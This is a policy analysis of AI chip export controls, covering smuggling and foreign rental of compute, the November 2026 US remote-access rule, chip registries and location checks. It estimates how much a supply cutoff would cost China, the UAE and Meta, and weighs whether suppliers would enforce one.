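On the earlier estimate, a complete cutoff in 2026 would deny China 2.3 to 4.6 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling at the rate of Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 would replace 10% to 21% of that. At the ends of Epoch AI's range, the share could be as low as 4% or as high as 56%.

Smuggled chips also offset less of the owner's loss than the same number of chips bought normally would, because they can sell for 1.5 to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI. Suppose a chip is worth $60,000 to the owner and normally costs $30,000, so the owner loses $30,000 on each chip it can't buy. If it pays a smuggler $45,000, it recovers only half of that loss, and at $60,000 it recovers nothing. But a government that needs the chips for security may value them so highly that the markup hardly matters.

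### Renting chips abroad

A company can also use a chip without importing it, by sending its data and programs over the internet to a data centre in another country, which runs them and sends back the results. Until November 2026 this was generally legal for Chinese companies, even with chips they couldn't buy, as long as the chips' owner didn't have its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains.

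The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity in foreign data centres would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. At 24%, renting adds nearly a third to what Chinese companies have at home. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so smuggling probably provides about as much as renting.

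Some data centres depend on a single Chinese customer. 황 (2026) reports in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* that DayOne, a Singapore operator, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one client, which Reuters presumed to be TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its main provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The requirement also covers computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those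 places.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts as 15,832 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. With that many, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 52 years. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that share work, so a company could rent smaller amounts in several unconnected places. These would be little use for training a leading model but enough to run many copies of one.

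The rule closes several obvious ways around it:

- It covers computing power that a Chinese company gets through an intermediary, and chips that a data centre installed earlier and later switches to Chinese customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).
- It covers data centres that train models for restricted companies or supply models to them (Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026)).
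- It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements.

The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Chinese companies can also still lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, though American authorities could watch or stop that more easily than rental in Malaysia. BIS may also lack the legal power to regulate renting at all. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to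 give it that power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the full effect isn't visible yet. The rule already seems to be hurting Chinese companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Nvidia has also stopped shipping the H200s that Washington had allowed it to sell to China.

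Asian data centres have begun offering their spare capacity to American customers (The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*). The price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Prices had started falling before the rule came out, so the rule can't be the only cause of the drop.

If BIS enforces the rule, China as a whole would probably replace 10% to 20% of what a complete cutoff denied it, nearly all through smuggling. If enforcement fails, renting could roughly double that.

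### What leaked computing lacks

A developer training a large model needs thousands of identical chips at about the same time. Most black-market sellers can't supply that many. Epoch AI cites one who said that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another who described a single order for 2,000. At 300 a time, a buyer would need 55 orders to match the 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3. If the Super Micro allegations are true, larger operations can supply complete servers in bulk. But an operation that big is more likely to attract investigators, and its customers lose their supply when it closes.

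Smuggled chips come without Nvidia's warranty or support. Local repair shops can make up for some of that, but a buyer that paid nearly double for its chips loses more when one fails.

Rented chips come with professional maintenance, and the customer doesn't have to pay for them in advance. But the customer never holds the chips, and the operator can end the rental at once. 황 reports that Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity shortly before the November rule, much as memory buyers had rushed to stockpile in December 2024. A reservation protects a customer much less than a stockpile does, because a later rule can cancel it.

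Renting also offers little secrecy. The operator knows who pays and how much computing power they use, even if it can't see what they are computing. An owner that tampered with its chips to hide a forbidden training run would gain little by moving the run to rented chips. Smuggled chips would hide it better, since inspectors have no record of them.

### A state and a well-known company

A state can spread its orders across many companies with no visible connection to it, and it doesn't have to fear prosecution. In most of the smuggling cases Grunewald reviews, a little-known company ordered and received far more chips than it had any clear use for. A state can also take over computing power from companies in its territory. This brings in no new chips, but it gives the state's most important projects as many as they need.

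A well-known American or European company would find smuggling much harder. It has auditors, lenders and employees who might report it, and courts can demand its records. Its easiest way around a cutoff would be to rent computing from ordinary cloud companies, as many AI developers already do. The November rule wouldn't stop it, because the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, not on what the customer has done. Suppliers that wanted to cut off such a company would have to make cloud companies refuse it as well.

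Being well known is less of a handicap where the government tolerates the trade in smuggled chips. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a smuggler only has to hide until the chips cross the border. Grunewald cites financing documents that show Moonshot AI renting banned Nvidia servers within China, though Moonshot disputes them. If suppliers cut off only one Chinese company, it could rent servers from others in China in the same way.

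Even a supplier's refusal to sell to one named company may not be complete. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for another eight months (Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If so, the shipments were an exception to the refusal rather than a way around it.

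### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would help against smuggling mainly by combining information that is now scattered. A supplier knows what it has sold to a small company in Bangkok, but may not know what others have sold it or how much electricity its data centres can draw. If the registry held all three figures, an order that needs a large part of a country's capacity would be hard to miss. In a step towards this, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

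A location check tests whether a chip is where it is registered. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server there. A single slow reply may be due to network congestion, but a chip that replies slowly every time should be inspected in person.

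The evidence that these measures would reduce leakage is indirect. The Megaspeed audit shows how badly the present system works. Nvidia had to send people to count the chips, up to two years after some of them were delivered, and the result is still in dispute. Regular location checks could have revealed a problem within weeks. Earlier discovery should also prevent later shipments, since smugglers tend to reuse the same route. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender also exposes its previous deals. But a registry doesn't ensure that anyone acts on its records, and neither measure addresses renting, where the chips are where they should be and data centres have to check their customers instead.

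Location checks also depend on the chip's key staying secret. An owner that has already tampered with its chips might extract the key and use it to answer the checks from another location. This matters less for enforcing a cutoff, because the chips to watch are the ones that other customers buy and might pass on to the offender. Those customers would have to defeat the check on every chip they diverted to avoid being noticed.

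## The size of the penalty for three kinds of owner

A supply cutoff does the most harm to an owner that has few chips now, plans to buy many more, and can't get them from anyone else. The United Arab Emirates comes closest to that description. Two years into a cutoff, it could have 49% to 89% less computing power than it had planned. For Meta, which is growing fast but might rent chips from other companies, the range is 28% to 76%. China would lose 6% at most, because suppliers already refuse to sell it most advanced chips.

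### What the ownership figures count

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited Epoch AI's ownership figures of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, including 1.12 million in China and 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI measures in H100-equivalents, so these figures are not counts of physical chips.

The difference is largest for China, which owns many weak chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists about 3.2 million chips that China bought legally from abroad or got from Huawei, and they amount to only 1.16 million H100-equivalents. Almost half are H20s, which Nvidia slowed down to satisfy American export rules. Each H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100.

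Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) own over 70% of the world total, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Companies based in mainland China own just over 5%, a figure that leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The 3.36 million is what remains after Epoch AI assigns chips to the owners it tracks, so errors in those owners' counts also affect it. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the remainder was about a million too high until April because Epoch AI had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips.

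OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use, so they hardly appear in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which credits rented chips to the cloud companies that own them. Refusing to sell chips to OpenAI would achieve little unless its cloud providers, including Microsoft and Oracle, also refused to serve it.

### Measuring the loss

The estimates below assume a cutoff starts on 1 January 2027. The shortfall is the computing power an owner fails to get, after substitution and leakage, as a percentage of what it would have had without the cutoff. In each table, the low column combines the assumptions that make the penalty smallest, and the high column combines those that make it largest. Chip failures hardly affect the comparison, because they would happen with or without the cutoff.

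Under the formula for an owner's share of world computing power, all three kinds of owner lose share at the same rate once their chip stocks stop growing, and each keeps only about 2% of its original share after four years. They differ in how many chips they planned to buy and how much of that supply they can replace.

### China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including rented ones. A second ChinaTalk study, based on what Chinese developers need to train and run their models, reached nearly the same total.

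| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese producers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rental abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

China has already experienced much of what a cutoff does. Its companies' stock of chips, excluding smuggled and rented ones, grew nearly five-fold, from about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI figures in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. But *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports that the world total has been growing 3.3-fold a year, which is about 11-fold over the same two years. China's share therefore fell by more than half, although smuggling made up some of the difference.

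Suppliers have little left to withhold from China. Nvidia's H20 sales, which ended in April 2025, came to about 224,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose China could again buy 200,000 a year, while domestic production and smuggling continued to add about 1.6 million. Ending those sales would leave China 4% below plan after one year, 6% after two and 7% after four. A cutoff would have no effect if suppliers were already selling China nothing. Renting chips abroad is worth much more to China, but the American rule of November 2026 already tries to stop it, so ending it cannot serve as a new threat.

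The threat becomes serious only if suppliers first restore access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers a case in which the United States lets China buy three million H200s in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this would be three million H100-equivalents. The think tank doesn't expect China to produce that much in a year until 2028 or 2029. The table assumes sales of that size every year from 2027.

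| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 3.5 million | 3.5 million | Estimate: 1.9 million in China a year earlier, plus 1.6 million from domestic output and smuggling |
| Denied purchases per year | 3 million | 3 million | Assumption: the H200 scenario continues |
| Domestic chips bought anyway, per year | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | Assumption: about half of 2026 output |
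| Substitution | 19% | 2% | Earlier estimate, allowing for weaker performance |
| Leakage | 20% | 10% | Earlier estimate, nearly all smuggling |
| **Shortfall after one year** | 26% | 38% | |
| **After two years** | 35% | 50% | |
| **After four years** | 42% | 60% | |

Even the low column may be too high, because Chinese companies might not buy three million H200s. Chip Briefing reports that Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba were expected to spend a combined $111 billion on data centres and other AI investments in 2026. If they spent 30% of that on H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, they would buy 1.1 million. Domestic producers and smugglers could then replace about three-quarters of the loss, leaving China only about 6% below plan after a year, so a small reopening gives suppliers almost no leverage.

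The four-year figures also assume that domestic output stays low. If Chinese memory production followed Epoch AI's optimistic path, Huawei alone could make at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030, and losing three million H200s a year would matter much less. Smuggled memory could also raise Huawei's output. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as it got from domestic suppliers in 2028, it would make about 11 million H100-equivalents that year. But the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

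Chinese buyers may also expect to lose access again whatever they do. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes Chinese concern that buying H200s would tie the country's AI to a supply that Washington can restrict at will. Reuters reported that officials repeatedly stalled, reviewed or narrowed the sales even after approving them. If buyers assume the 30% yearly risk of losing access used in the earlier example, the four-year loss they expect from a cutoff falls by about half.

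Restoring China's access to chips would also increase its stock, which would weaken a later cutoff. After one year of sales, China would have about seven million H100-equivalents instead of 3.5 million. A cutoff then would leave it at most 25% below plan a year later, compared with 38% for a cutoff at the beginning of 2027. To keep the threat equally strong, suppliers would have to increase their sales every year.

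### The United Arab Emirates

The largest AI project in the Emirates is Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Decoder reports that G42, an AI company based in the city, is paying for it, while OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it. G42 will probably also own the chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). That entry projects 253,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and about two million in January 2028. These figures are construction forecasts, and the entry still listed no working chips when Epoch AI updated it in mid-November.

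The reported export agreements allow fewer chips than the building plans require. They let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, which is 390,000 H100-equivalents at the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 output. Completing the site by January 2028 would take nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents in about a year, so the site will be late unless the allowance grows.

| | Low | High | Basis |
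|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 0.25 million | 0.25 million | Epoch AI projection for Stargate UAE only |
| Denied purchases per year | 0.39 million | 1.77 million | Reported allowance, or the pace needed to finish on time |
| Substitution | 5% | 0% | Assumption: Huawei has few chips to export |
| Leakage | 30% | 5% | Assumption: mostly rental abroad |
| **Shortfall after one year** | 39% | 83% | |
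| **After two years** | 49% | 89% | |
| **After four years** | 56% | 92% | |

The high column covers the case where purchases continue at the same pace after the first site is full. The Emirates' plans leave room for this. ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push* describes the one-gigawatt site as part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster.

G42 could rent some of the computing power it lost. Epoch AI lists G42 and Anthropic as users of Lake Mariner, a data centre owned by the cloud company Fluidstack. The November rule, aimed mainly at Chinese companies, wouldn't prevent this. But the Emirates want to become a centre for AI, and renting computing power in another country does little for that aim.

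Cutting off G42 could also make its existing chips less useful. OpenAI is supposed to use them, and both OpenAI and Oracle could withdraw their staff. G42 would still have the hardware, but it would need new customers and people who could run it.

The threat weakens as more of the site's planned chips are delivered. If Stargate UAE reached two million H100-equivalents in January 2028 and suppliers cut it off then, under the same assumptions it would be 11% to 44% below plan a year later, instead of 39% to 83%. A state that plans to tamper with its chips therefore has an incentive to wait until suppliers have delivered most of them.

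Many other countries depend similarly on imports. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that Nvidia earned 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue from "sovereign AI", its loose term for projects that build up a country's own AI capacity. Nvidia named Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main customers. None of them has a domestic producer comparable to Huawei, so a cutoff would probably affect their plans as it would the Emirates' plans.

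### Meta

Meta's capital spending was $39.2 billion in 2024 and $72.2 billion in 2025, and it planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026. Much of this pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia equipment reached about 30% of Meta's capital spending in 2024. At that share, Meta would spend up to about $44 billion on Nvidia equipment in 2026, including networking as well as chips.

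Meta's purchases in H100-equivalents are easier to estimate from its share of Nvidia's sales, which Epoch AI puts at about 13% in 2025. If Meta also bought 13% of Nvidia's estimated output of 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, it added about three million that year. It probably had about 1.6 million before that, which is 13% of the roughly 12 million Nvidia H100-equivalents among the 20.2 million sold worldwide. Meta would then have about 4.6 million at the end of 2026, not counting chips from AMD or those it designs itself.

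Data-centre records offer a rough check on the estimated stock. Five Meta sites in Epoch AI's data should hold about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or 39% of the estimate. That share is plausible because Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the records cover 44% of the world's AI computing power. Another site, Hyperion, should grow from zero H100-equivalents in December 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028.

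| | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 4.6 million | 4.6 million | Estimate from Meta's share of Nvidia sales |
| Denied purchases in 2027 | 4.5 million | 6 million | Assumption: 49% or 100% more than in 2026 |
| Yearly growth after that | 49% | 100% | Assumption: spending stays flat, or grows about 34% a year |
| Substitution | 10% | 0% | Assumption: Meta's own chips |
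| Leakage | 50% | 5% | Assumption: cloud companies may rent to Meta, or nearly all refuse |
| **Shortfall after one year** | 20% | 54% | |
| **After two years** | 28% | 76% | |
| **After four years** | 35% | 90% | |

The leakage range is wide because Meta already rents from Google and CoreWeave. If suppliers refused to sell to Meta but kept selling to Google and CoreWeave, those two could buy extra chips and rent them to Meta, though at a higher price. Meta's own chips are a weaker defence because TSMC or another outside factory has to make them. Google would be better protected if only Nvidia refused to sell, because its own chips provide almost four million of its five million H100-equivalents. It would lose that protection if TSMC joined the cutoff.

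A company may also lose customers, finance and staff, none of which the table counts:

- **Customers.** Meta has no cloud business, and its existing chips could keep choosing posts and advertisements for its users. It would lose business gradually as competitors' systems improved. A cloud company would suffer sooner, since customers who needed more capacity would have to go elsewhere.
- **Finance.** The five big American owners were on course to spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly need outside money. Outside investors will own part of Hyperion, and a building without chips earns them little. If a third of Meta's 2026 spending went on buildings and power for chips due later, a cutoff could leave about $48 billion of assets idle.
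- **Staff.** Researchers who need large clusters could leave for a rival that can still buy chips. This might be the fastest of the three losses, because people can resign long before the old chips are out of date.

Nobody has good figures for these losses. The losses could easily be enough to deter a listed company from tampering, since its share price would fall on the day of the announcement. They would matter less to the Emirates, which have state money, and least to China, where the government can direct banks and customers to support a company.

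### Which assumption matters most

For each owner, the table starts from the high two-year result, then changes either the owner's purchases or its replacements to the value that makes the penalty smallest. For China, the lower purchase figure is what it buys today, without restored access.

| Owner | High result | With smaller purchases | With more substitution and leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, access restored | 50% | 0% to 6% | 35% |
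| United Arab Emirates | 89% | 72% | 61% |
| Meta | 76% | 67% | 32% |

The size of the penalty for China depends almost entirely on whether China has access to chips that it could lose. For Meta, the largest uncertainty is whether cloud companies would also refuse to serve it. If Meta could rent half of what it lost and make another tenth itself, it would be only 32% below plan after two years, even if its purchases doubled every year. China's shortfall would be larger than that if it regained access and then lost it, so fast growth alone doesn't make an owner vulnerable.

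With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 50% chance of punishment, the deterrence rule turns the four-year losses into an expected loss of 1.2 to 7.8 times the present chip stock for the Emirates and 0.8 to 4.6 times for Meta. For China, the expected loss is 0.6 to 0.9 times its present stock with restored access, but at most 7% of that stock without it, so even a modest gain would make tampering worthwhile in the second case. All these figures somewhat overstate the value lost because they don't subtract the price of the chips.

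## Whether suppliers would impose a cutoff and keep it

The expected losses calculated for China, the United Arab Emirates and Meta assume a 50% chance that tampering leads to a cutoff. That may be too high for a very large customer, or for a country negotiating over trade with the suppliers' governments. The United States tightened its rules on selling Nvidia chips to China in April 2025, loosened them within months, and tightened them again in November 2026. China meanwhile kept out most of the chips the United States had agreed to sell, so it had little to fear from losing them.

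### Who has to refuse

A complete cutoff requires several kinds of company to refuse to sell to the same chip owner. The table shows what the owner could do if one of them kept selling.

| Supplier | What the owner could do if it kept selling |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | Buy more of the chips its software already runs on |
| AMD and other chip designers | Switch to their accelerators and adapt its software |
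| TSMC | Have its own chip design manufactured |
| SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Get memory for accelerators from a domestic chipmaker |
| Cloud companies | Rent what it can't buy |

In the earlier three-year example, the owner lost 117 units. If one more designer kept selling and covered another 40% of the owner's planned purchases, the loss would drop to 39 units, and the expected loss would drop from 59 to about 20. The other suppliers would still give up their own sales, but the penalty would be only a third as large.

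A willing designer still needs chips to sell, though. AMD depends on TSMC and the same few memory makers as Nvidia, and Nvidia has already reserved much of their output. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity at $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion six months earlier. Multi-year memory contracts account for most of the latest rise.

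The American government can also bind most of these companies at once, because its rules reach foreign factories that use American technology. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires chip manufacturers to get a licence before handing over certain advanced chips, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorised", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A designer based in Israel, for example, can't qualify as authorised, so it needs approval. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to the Emirates, except in deals that involve only preapproved organisations. Washington could cut off G42 in Abu Dhabi by refusing the licences.

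Coordinating governments is therefore the harder problem. Japan and the Netherlands have often been slow to follow American export controls, and South Korea or Taiwan could also delay enforcement if either were unwilling to cooperate.

### Sales at stake

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that. If Meta's share of data-centre sales was still about 13%, as in 2025, Nvidia sold it roughly $14 billion of equipment that quarter. At a gross margin of 75%, losing those sales would cost Nvidia over $10 billion a quarter in gross profit.

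But Nvidia would lose that much only if nobody else bought the chips, and in 2026 other customers were waiting for them. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is 10% to 14% of a year's sales at the latest quarterly rate. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, replied that the backlog of orders meant the rule wouldn't affect total revenue. She had an incentive to reassure investors, but her claim is plausible while chips are this scarce.

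A cutoff is most believable during a shortage, when the supplier can resell the chips and the owner has the most trouble finding replacements. In a glut, Nvidia would still have to pay for the memory it had ordered and would find it much harder to turn away a big customer. Governments have other reasons for caution, including Beijing's threat of unspecified countermeasures after the November rule.

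### American policy since 2025

In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for Nvidia's slowed-down H20 chips, but in July it said it would grant the licences. The reversal brought Nvidia few new sales because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying H20s. In the worked example, the owner would lose only about 12 units from a three-month cutoff.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for H200-class chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Among other conditions, which include a limit on volume, the exporter has to certify that:

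- the sale won't delay orders from American customers;
- the buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory will test chips from every shipment.

The rule calls the new policy "discretionary", so an exporter that meets every condition gets a review but not necessarily a licence.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the agency's press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government also had a small financial interest in the sales. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes a 25% tariff on chips of this class, which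 Trump linked to his plan to take a quarter of the H200 revenue.

The sales stopped in November 2026. Kress told investors on 17 November that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China, but she gave no reason. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* links the original permission to Trump's strong personal relationship with Jensen Huang, who had stopped being Nvidia's chief executive the week before. If the sales depended on that relationship, buyers could not have relied on them to last.

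In early December, exporters could still apply for H200 licences, but Nvidia wasn't shipping. BIS would normally refuse applications for faster chips. According to Tao, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that controls would tighten further if officials confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Congress was also pushing for tighter controls. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

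American restrictions on a single company have been steadier. Huawei has been on the Entity List for more than seven years, while the restriction on selling H20 chips to China lasted three months. A cutoff for tampering would be more like the Huawei case if suppliers aimed it at one offender.

### Chips that Beijing would not let in

*Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that in January 2026, the month BIS began reviewing export applications, Chinese customs agents were told to block H200 imports. Beijing also told companies to limit Nvidia purchases to their operations abroad. Shanghai and other cities had begun requiring state-owned data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers.

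Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress on 14 July that a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. The two statements are compatible, since Lutnick was describing revenue up to April and a few chips could have arrived between then and mid-July. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that the US had licensed more buyers by then, but deliveries remained negligible.

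Beijing loosened its limits on H200 imports slightly in the summer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first approved deliveries, which went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters story published by CNA.

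That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter to 25 October, and Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that not all of this came from H200s. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or some may have come through other sellers. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and may also be too high.

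### How much China wants the chips

Chinese companies want more Nvidia chips. At the end of October, a seller in mainland China was offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, with a total list price of more than $35 billion.

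The Chinese government puts more weight on independence. Officials reportedly told companies in July that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and should favour Chinese processors to run models. Beijing therefore still sees some value in the H200 for the work that Chinese chips do least well.

By the earlier estimate, losing 200,000 H200s a year would leave China only a few percent below plan. The losses were much larger in the scenario with restored access, which assumed three million a year. Washington can't create that much leverage through licences alone, because Beijing also has to let the chips in.

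Beijing's reasons for refusing are less clear. It may want to reserve customers for Huawei, or it may expect Washington to change its mind again. If distrust is the main reason, a supplier with a better record could make renewed sales more attractive. But promises of future sales will have little effect if Beijing would prefer domestic chips even when a foreign supplier is reliable.

### Losing leverage by using it

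Jordamøn argues that three years of American restrictions taught China not to depend on American chips. Washington granted access, revoked it and restored it on a political timetable that no company could plan around, so Chinese planners invested in replacements. By the time the H200 became available, they had already committed the money.

Repeated cutoffs can make later threats much weaker. Suppose suppliers cut off the owner in the worked example three times, for three years each. The owner replaces 10% of its purchases the first time, 30% the second and 50% the third, and gets another 10% through leakage each time. Its loss falls from 156 units to 117 and then to 78. If the chance of punishment is 50%, the expected loss exceeds a 50-unit gain from tampering the first two times but not the third.

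Jordamøn's main evidence is investment that followed the controls, such as a $47.5 billion national semiconductor fund launched in 2024. But that was China's third such fund, and Beijing had been funding chip independence since the first in 2014, well before the 2022 controls. The controls probably sped up a policy that would have existed anyway. The November halt may do the same. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips.

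Defenders of the controls can reply that denying China chips slowed it while it built alternatives. China's share of world computing power fell by more than half in 2024 and 2025, and Huawei's output is still under 4% of Nvidia's. Tao cites a CNBC report that restricted access to chips and efforts to stop Chinese companies training on American models' answers could widen the gap between the two countries' best models through 2027. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, conceded in a state newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time".

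Both arguments can be right, because slowing a rival and deterring tampering are different aims. Three or four years of delay may justify the controls as a way to slow China, even if they create a stronger Huawei. But the controls left suppliers with little to withhold as a penalty for tampering. They also gave Chinese companies little incentive to change their conduct, since nothing a company did would reliably have restored its supply. If suppliers cut off an owner only for proven tampering, and resumed sales after repairs and inspection, other owners would have a reason to comply as well as a reason to look for other suppliers.

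### Punishing a national leader or a major customer

Governments are less likely to cut off their own leading AI companies than foreign ones. The November rule exempts American companies from some of its licence requirements. Export controls govern shipments abroad, so the US government would need another law to stop Nvidia selling chips to Meta's data centres at home. Officials would also worry that a cutoff would help China.

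A government may have less reason to fear that a cutoff would weaken its national AI industry if the country has several strong AI companies. Chips denied to Meta would go to competitors such as Google and Microsoft, and the country's total supply would hardly change, provided those competitors had enough data center space and power. They might even lobby for the penalty. A government would hesitate more if the offender were far ahead of its competitors, or if the country had only one strong AI company.

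A chip maker that cut off a customer on its own would risk future sales as well as current ones. Google already makes most of its own accelerators, and a customer that Nvidia punished would have a strong reason to do the same. Nvidia could also lose to AMD a customer it had spent years winning. Nvidia would therefore find it much easier to follow a legal order that applied to every chip designer than to refuse sales voluntarily.

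Nvidia has accepted some smaller losses. It ended Hopper sales worth about 2% of its quarterly revenue. In November it also told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, though the effect is unclear. Nvidia took both steps under heavy political pressure, and they are weak evidence that it would refuse a customer worth 13% of its sales.

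### Automatic penalties

Suppliers could make the threat more believable by setting the penalty in advance. A sales contract might require a current inspection certificate before each delivery. If inspectors found tampering, or the owner turned them away, deliveries would stop until inspectors cleared the site. The cutoff would start without anyone having to make a new decision, and anyone who wanted to end it early would have to break the contract.

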